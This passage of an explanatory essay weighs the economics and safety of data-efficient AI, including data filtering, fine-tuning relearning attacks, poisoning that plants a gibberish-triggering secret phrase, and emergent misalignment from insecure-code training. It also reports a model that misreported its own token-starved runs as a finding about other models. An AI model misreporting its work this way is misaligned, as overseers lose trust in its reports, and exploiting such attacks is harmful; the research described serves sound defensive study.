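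At these rates, 100,000 examples would take 300 experts about a month. This is consistent with Patel's estimate of hundreds or more experts per skill in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

| Cost in the first year | With 100,000 examples | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert examples | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Integration | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Checking | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Running the model | $80,000 | $80,000 |
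| Total | $6,080,000 | $1,085,000 |

If a model needed 1,000 times fewer examples, the first-year cost would fall by a factor of 5.6. A million-fold gain would reduce the requirement to a tenth of one example, but would save at most $5,000 more than the 1,000-fold gain.

If examples make up a share s of the total cost, making them free would reduce the total by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Here s is 82%, so the total can fall by a factor of at most about 5.6. For it to fall by a factor of a million, s would have to be at least 99.9999%.

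Spector said "easier", which doesn't have to mean cheaper. Finding one expert for a little over a week is much less trouble than hiring 300 for a month. A model that learned quickly might also need less checking, as a new employee does after the first few weeks. If the insurer had to check only one claim in 20, the first year would cost $610,000, a tenth of the original total, which is a big improvement but far less than a factor of a million.

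Many companies today need fewer examples than the 100,000-example column shows, because a model can often do an office task from written instructions and a few examples in its prompt, without further training. The saving applies only to tasks where this doesn't work well enough.

The lab's argument is much stronger for rare tasks. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a year of a kind that no other company handles. It would need a century to collect 100,000 examples, but only about five weeks to collect 100. The company couldn't buy the missing records at any price, so a data-efficient model would make possible something that it can't do now.

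Automating the work might still not be worthwhile. If an employee takes two hours over each case, the work costs $100,000 a year. The model would do it for $5,800 a year, including checking, but integration would cost $500,000, so the company would need more than five years to recover its money. Once data is cheap, integration becomes the obstacle. AI that writes software may lower the cost of integration too, but for reasons unrelated to data efficiency.

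### Training once and using it billions of times

The insurer in this example pays for all its training data. An AI company that sold the same model to 1,000 insurers could spread the $5 million across them, at $5,000 each. The thousandfold gain would then save each insurer less than half a percent of its first-year costs.

Patel thinks inefficient learning can be worthwhile mainly because a model's learning can be reused many times. He imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would be near retirement when they finished reading and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can train a model this way because it can use the trained model in billions of sessions. A cost of $5 million spread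 over a billion uses is half a cent per use.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly concludes that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. Running another copy of a trained model costs only the compute, which can be far less than a salary. On this view, people's work is secure only if automating it would cost more than the wages saved and it also changes faster than models can learn it, whether through training or from a few examples.

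The second condition probably applies to a lot of work. When a new tax rule takes effect, there are no worked examples of it, and by the time there are 100,000, the rule may have changed. Patel says that some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for older technology to automate. He says others, including software engineering, involve daily problems that are very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, largely because AI makes them more useful.

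Aidan Smith has said that a data-efficient model could be expensive to run, and amortization also changes the value of such a model. Suppose the data-efficient model in the insurance example costs ten times as much to run as the ordinary one, or $8 a claim instead of 80 cents. It saves $4,995,000 on examples but costs $7.20 more per claim, so the ordinary model becomes cheaper overall after about 694,000 claims. A single insurer would take seven years to process that many, while an AI company with 100 such customers would take 25 days.

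A data-efficient model with high running costs would suit rare tasks, but AI companies would have little reason to use it for common ones. A company could avoid some of those costs by having the model do a common task for a while, then training a smaller model on the results.

Running costs already limit what companies use AI for. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Better data efficiency wouldn't make those tasks affordable unless it also made models cheaper to run. Stanciuc reports that Flapping Airplanes plans to sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies. The lab's software for chips could do this without any progress on data efficiency.

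Other developers are reducing running costs with ordinary methods. Mowshowitz describes Fable 5.2 as considerably cheaper than the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using everyday computer programs. The new model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Estimates of how much compute a humanlike learner would need vary widely. Byrnes expects one gaming graphics card to be enough for human-level AI, even to train it from scratch, though he bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that training will come within a factor of 1,000 of the best such card, because most known ways to save data use more compute. The best Slowrun result, which used about 74 times the usual compute, fits the second view.

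A better learning method might be worth more to its owner than its effect on costs suggests, because it would be hard to copy. Patel notes that the best open models were only about four months behind the leading closed ones, and he thinks data is the reason. A lab can ask a rival's model millions of questions and train on the answers. This transfers much of what the model learned from expensive data, but it doesn't reveal how the model was trained. If Patel is right, a lab with a secret method would keep its lead longer than a lab with a secret dataset.

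### Robots and scientific data

Asher Spector thinks some kinds of robot aren't commercially useful yet because of "a limited data problem, not a hardware problem". His evidence is that people can already make robots do useful work by remote control. If an operator can get a robot to load a dishwasher this way, the robot's cameras, motors and grippers must be good enough for the task.

This is another existence proof, and a good one, but only for jobs an operator can do. Some jobs are impossible for operators, for example because the robot's fingers can't measure how hard they are squeezing. The proof also doesn't show that the robot would be fast, reliable or cheap enough to sell.

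The argument also shows only that the robot lacks a good enough controller, and more data is just one way to get one. The operator controls the robot with a human brain, which has some 100 trillion synapses and doesn't have to fit inside the machine. If the robot's own network is too small, as may be the case in self-driving cars, the robot could need a bigger computer rather than more data.

Still, robotics has little data compared with language. In 2024, the startup Physical Intelligence trained its first general-purpose model on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. Another startup, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025 and said it was adding 10,000 a week. A person is awake for about 105,000 hours before turning 18, so Generalist's total was less than the waking hours of three childhoods. By mid-2026, Patel put the field's total at millions of hours. A leading language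 model, by contrast, is trained on tens of thousands of times more words than a person hears and reads while growing up.

Robots may therefore be clumsy because current methods need far more data than anyone has collected. Nobody knows how much would be enough, and the value of a better method depends on that amount. If an operator and a robot together cost $30 an hour, 10 million hours of recordings would cost $300 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. Ten billion hours would cost $300 billion, and a thousandfold gain in data efficiency could create an industry by cutting that to $300 million.

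A robotics company can need fewer robot recordings, even without a breakthrough in data efficiency, if it first trains its model on ordinary video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained this way and then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings, though only for simple tasks.

In scientific research, the time experiments take limits how much data is available. A chemist may need a week to make and test one molecule, and a cancer trial may have to follow a patient for five years to get one result. A model that needed a hundredth of the data could save years in such work.

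However, scientists need some of their data to distinguish real effects from chance, and no learning method can remove that need. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. A trial needs almost 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A brilliant doctor who saw 10 patients in each group couldn't reliably tell whether the drug worked, and neither could a perfect AI. The AI might do better by predicting which drugs are worth testing, or by finding a measurement that responds more strongly to the drug than recovery does.

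The same limit applies to trading, another field where the founders see demand. Twenty-five years of daily prices for a stock are only about 6,300 numbers, most of which reflect chance. Most people can't beat the market either, so the human brain is not proof that a better learner could.

### Would less data force deeper understanding?

Spector places models on a spectrum from finding statistical patterns to really understanding things, with today's models somewhere in the middle. He suggests that training on less data might "force" a model to understand everything it has seen. Such a model might know fewer facts but reason better. His brother Ben calls this difference extremely important, because he wants AI to discover things in science and medicine that people aren't smart enough to find.

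Experiments on neural networks suggest that reducing the training data makes models memorize more of it and generalize less well. The idea that less data would have the opposite effect is appealing because people forget most of what they read but can often apply the point of it to something new.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks first memorized the training examples but got new ones wrong. Much later, they suddenly learned the rule and got nearly everything right. In one case, memorizing took about 1,000 training steps and learning the rule took almost a million. Power and colleagues called this "grokking". Learning the rule took even longer when the networks had fewer training examples.

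Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation in 2023. A network that memorizes has to store something for every example, so it needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while a rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples it covers. Training with weight decay favors whichever solution needs smaller parameters, so the network settles on the rule only if there are enough examples that memorizing them would take larger parameters. When Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a much smaller set of examples, the networks went back to memorizing.

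Language models have more than enough capacity to memorize a small corpus. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and found that they begin to generalize once the data exceeds their capacity. The largest single network that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had 1.4 billion parameters, so it could store about 5 billion bits. That is about six times the 0.8 billion bits in its training text, assuming roughly 4 bits per token, which helps explain why the network needed such strong weight decay.

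Spector's hypothesis therefore seems to reverse cause and effect. A method that pushed a network toward general rules, for example by penalizing memorization, would let it learn from a smaller corpus, but a small corpus doesn't push an ordinary network toward understanding. If Flapping Airplanes found such a method, its models might well reason better for the amount they knew, and presumably better still if they were also trained on the whole internet. Spector seems to agree with at least part of this, since he said that a model should be able to use the entire internet but shouldn't need to.

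So far, models trained on very little text have been worse at both facts and reasoning. The standard BabyLM model trained on 10 million words did no better than guessing at keeping track of objects in boxes. Phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft researchers built in 2023, is better evidence for Spector. It was trained on about 7 billion tokens of carefully chosen code and machine-written textbooks, and it did better on a standard coding test than StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters that was trained on about a trillion tokens. Giving up breadth can apparently leave a model more capacity for skill. But the textbooks were generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on far more text, so phi-1 indirectly depended on more data than its own corpus contained.

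Models trained on vast amounts of data can also work out general rules. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand it had invented while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The notes recorded where things were, how they affected one another and what to do next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to deal with combat and moving guards. This looks a lot like understanding, if understanding means having a model of how something works and using it to plan.

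Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn the games, but it was expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The same money would have bought more than 1,000 human attempts.

### Where data-hungry models succeed and fail

In January 2026, Cahn wrote that data was the bottleneck to scaling AI further. Since then, AI built with data-hungry methods has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem is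 whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude found an operator that does not, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI needs humanlike data efficiency before it can have original insights. Ben Spector hoped for AI that could do what people fundamentally couldn't, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Training on nearly everything published in mathematics may even have helped, since a proof can depend on connecting ideas from fields that no one person knows well.

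Mathematics is an unusually favorable subject, however, because a computer can check a formal proof. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn compute into data. A model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns from those. With a reliable checker, a developer can keep producing new training data as long as there are problems of the right difficulty. Results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about fields where checking an answer takes a laboratory or an experienced colleague.

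Office work is often like that, and the best models still fall short at it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that employees do at Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

Only some of the failures look like problems with data efficiency. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have learned that Epoch leaves things out of its charts. Flapping Airplanes wants to fix this kind of failure.

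Other mistakes came more from poor judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In the later round, Hong found that models tended to keep their first attempt and to choose their own work over better work by people. More data-efficient learning would help with these habits if it let models learn from a few corrections, but the tests graded finished work and didn't measure how quickly a model improves with feedback.

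The result that no model passed any task should also be interpreted carefully, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% a month later. If the two rounds are comparable, the new version closed almost half of the remaining gap to Epoch's standard. Anthropic hadn't announced any breakthrough in data efficiency. Cahn expects research like Flapping Airplanes' to take five to ten years. By then, models that need large amounts of data may already do most of the common office tasks that the founders hope to make easier, which would leave the lab with rare tasks, robots and slow experiments.

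## Effects on safety

Flapping Airplanes' founders have talked a lot about what data-efficient AI could do for science and business, but hardly at all about its dangers. As of early December 2026, the lab doesn't appear to have published a safety policy or explained how it would test a model before release. The launch material quoted by IQ.wiki contains nothing about risk. Cahn calls the company a "pure play" on reaching AGI, but he doesn't discuss the risks of AGI in his essay.

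The founders came closest to discussing safety in their February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, when Asher Spector said to expect "unknowable, alien" changes in capability. He seems to have meant this as a promise, but it is also a reason for caution, because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't imagined.

So far, the arguments about data efficiency and safety come from people other than the founders, or are inferences from experiments on ordinary models. The founders may have plans they haven't published, and a year-old lab with no product needs a safety policy less than a company with a billion users does.

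### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model could learn all it needed from 100 million words, people could read its entire training text. At 250 words a minute, this would take about 6,700 hours, or a month's work for about 40 people. Reading 40 trillion tokens at the same speed would take a million working years, so developers of large models have to use software to choose what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting accurate labels at that scale a critical challenge.

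Even imperfect filtering can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the last 50 billion tokens, a gentler version passed suspicious documents to a second model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It removed about 5% of the documents in this stage instead of 9%. The second model's checks took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

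O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them (continuing their training) on text about the subject they had filtered out of the training data. Such attacks matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, probably because they hide knowledge without removing it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

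But 300 million tokens is slightly more than a person hears and reads by age 18. A graduate student who reads 300 papers of 8,000 words each takes in about 3 million tokens, and may well know the specialty by then. If a filtered model learned as data-efficiently as the student, an attacker might need only a hundredth of the 300 million tokens that these models resisted. Some of the protection from filtering therefore comes from the data inefficiency that Flapping Airplanes wants to eliminate.

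Greater data efficiency could also make the documents that a filter misses more dangerous. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of a million dangerous documents. A model that needed 1,000 times less data could learn as much from the remaining 1,000 as an ordinary model would from the full million. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this risk in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and give an early example. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained snatches of French, and the model picked up basic French.

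Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent reduction in compute was only about 30-fold. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which counters the concern that a model has to understand a dangerous subject before it can learn to avoid it.

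Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured relearning directly, again with medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, equivalent to about 4 billion tokens for their billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This experiment measured something different from the one by O'Brien and colleagues, though its result looks far worse. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the subject itself, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by getting used to how they are written. The fine-tuning surely didn't restore all the medical knowledge in the removed text.

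Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many, with little damage to its general performance. The slowdown grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. This suggests developers could make a subject hard to learn as well as leave it out. However, the technique runs gradient descent in reverse, and Flapping Airplanes may replace gradient descent.

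An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A better learner would make this weakness worse. None of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the information in the prompt.

Data efficiency also does not guarantee a small training set. Spector has said that a model should be able to use the entire internet. A company that wanted the strongest possible model would probably train a data-efficient learner on all the data it had. The training text would then be too long for anyone to read, and each document the filter missed would affect the model more than it would affect a less efficient learner.

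### Teaching values from few examples

Developers want their models to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, even in situations that training didn't cover. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. If a model could learn a value from 100 examples, a company could have its best people write and debate every one, which isn't practical with 100,000.

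Pretrained models can already learn some behavior from very few examples. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta turned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters into a decent assistant with only 1,000 examples, 13 of which involved harmful or hostile requests. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which is impressive for 13 examples but too low for any company to release it.

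Training a model on bad examples in one area can also change its behavior in others. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and a more data-efficient learner might learn the same thing from a handful of examples.

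Somebody could also plant such examples on purpose. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The number stayed about the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A more data-efficient model might need fewer malicious documents, but people would also have a better chance of finding them if the training corpus were small enough to read.

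The harder problem is that a few examples usually fit more than one value. Suppose a model sees 20 conversations in which an assistant admits a mistake after a customer complains. It could learn to admit all mistakes, or only those somebody has noticed. A thousand more conversations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two rules, but one in which the assistant admits a mistake nobody had noticed might. People tend to choose the first rule mostly because their prior includes an understanding of why honesty matters. A machine that learned just as fast with a different prior could thoroughly learn the wrong rule.

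### Learning after release

AI companies normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it, so customers use the same model that the testers examined. Data efficiency would make it practical for a model to keep learning on the job, as a new employee does. The longer it learned, the less the original test results would apply to it.

If a model can learn to handle insurance claims from 100 examples, it can also learn a bad habit from that many. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year handles about 270 a day, so this could happen in less than half a day. For instance, staff in a hurry might approve a few unfair rejections, and the model could learn from those approvals to reject more claims unfairly. An ordinary model that needed 100,000 examples would take a year to pick up the same habit. Microsoft had a crude version of this problem in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant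 to learn from its conversations. The company took Tay offline within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

A company can avoid all this by training a model with a data-efficient method and then freezing its parameters as usual. It could also let the model learn during the day, repeat the safety tests each night and restore the previous version if the model failed. That would be manageable for one model but expensive for 1,000 customers' copies that had all learned different things, and it would miss any fault the tests didn't cover. However, fast learning would help with repairs, since a few corrections might fix a fault the same afternoon it was found, without waiting for the next release.

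### Models that have read less

Language models learn from human writing, which gives people some idea of what to expect from them. They also do much of their reasoning in words that a person or another program can check. A model trained on far less text, with a new loss function and a new training method, might have neither advantage. Researchers might also have to rebuild many of their tools for looking inside models, since they designed them for current networks.

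It isn't clear, though, that training on more text makes a model more human. Oh and Linzen showed that the models that predict text best are a worse match for human readers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its game notes in a shorthand of its own. Human writing is also full of manipulation, threats and stories about machines that turn on their makers, so a model trained on less of it might have fewer bad examples to draw on. If the lab gave a model something like a childhood, people might find it easier to understand than a chatbot. No such model is available to examine yet, so the arguments on both sides are guesswork.

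### Rules based on training compute

Some of the main AI laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because so far the most capable models have needed huge data centers that few companies can afford.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

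California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Flapping Airplanes has no product on sale, so it would be exempt from that last requirement even if it trained a model above the threshold.

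The table compares several training runs with these thresholds, using the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D where the total isn't public. It assumes that a top gaming graphics card does about 2 × 10^14 operations a second, and that a brain-sized network has 150 trillion parameters.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card for a year | 6 × 10^21 | 1,600 times lower |
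| Magic's match for DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | 1.6 × 10^23 | 63 times lower |
| A brain-sized network, one pass over 280 million tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 | 40 times lower |
| 1,000 gaming cards for a year | 6 × 10^24 | 1.6 times lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below |
| A brain-sized network, 1,000 passes over 280 million tokens | 2.5 × 10^26 | 25 times higher |

Magic's result shows that ordinary progress in compute efficiency is already weakening these thresholds. Better data efficiency could raise or lower the total compute used in training. A brain-sized network that made one pass over everything a person hears and reads by age 18 would be well below both thresholds, but 1,000 passes, close to the 960 used in the best Slowrun result, would put it above both.

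If Byrnes's 2025 prediction is right and one gaming graphics card can train human-level AI, compute thresholds would not work for regulating it. The card would have to run for about 1,600 years to reach the EU's threshold and 16,000 years to reach California's. A threshold low enough to cover a single card would also cover many harmless projects.

The LessWrong author thinks that learning from less data mostly requires more computation, and so expects rules on compute to stay relevant. The author is much less sure of this for running models than for training them, and thinks a finished human-level model might fit on one gaming graphics card. But that model probably couldn't improve itself much further on the same card, because serious learning would still take too much computation.

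This argument supports existing thresholds less than it seems to. Its minimum for training is about 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming card. A thousand of those cards running for a year would still fall short of the EU's threshold, and reaching California's in a year would take 16,000. The current thresholds would work only if the true requirement were well above that minimum.

According to Stanciuc, co-founder Spector told Bloomberg that the company wants to train AI with less computing power as well as less data. But co-founder Smith's guess that data-efficient models may be larger suggests that they would need more computing power.

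Several results would help to settle the dispute. Byrnes's view would gain support if a model learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from 100 billion, without a bigger network or extra passes, and the gain held up in larger models. A program that started from nothing on one graphics card and learned language, games and robot control about as fast as a person would be even stronger evidence. GPT-BERT's tenfold gain without extra passes slightly supports his view. The LessWrong author's view would gain support if each new record in data efficiency kept taking more total computation than standard training needs for the same result, as Slowrun's does, or if the gains appeared only in very large networks. However, a first success that took a lot of computation wouldn't settle the question for long, since developers often find ways to do something with less computation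 once they know it is possible.

The first human-level learner might well exceed the thresholds even if Byrnes is right about the minimum. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the big AI companies plan to automate AI research and then use the automated researchers to solve the data-efficiency problem. A company that succeeded would have large data centers and a strong incentive to use them. The rules would then apply to its model, but not to a cheaper version that a smaller group trained later, after learning the method.

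Both laws leave some room to adjust. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold based on what the model can do or how many people use it. California's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the state's definitions by January 2027. But officials can only assess a model they know about, and a few gaming cards in an office are harder to spot than a data center because they look like any other computers.
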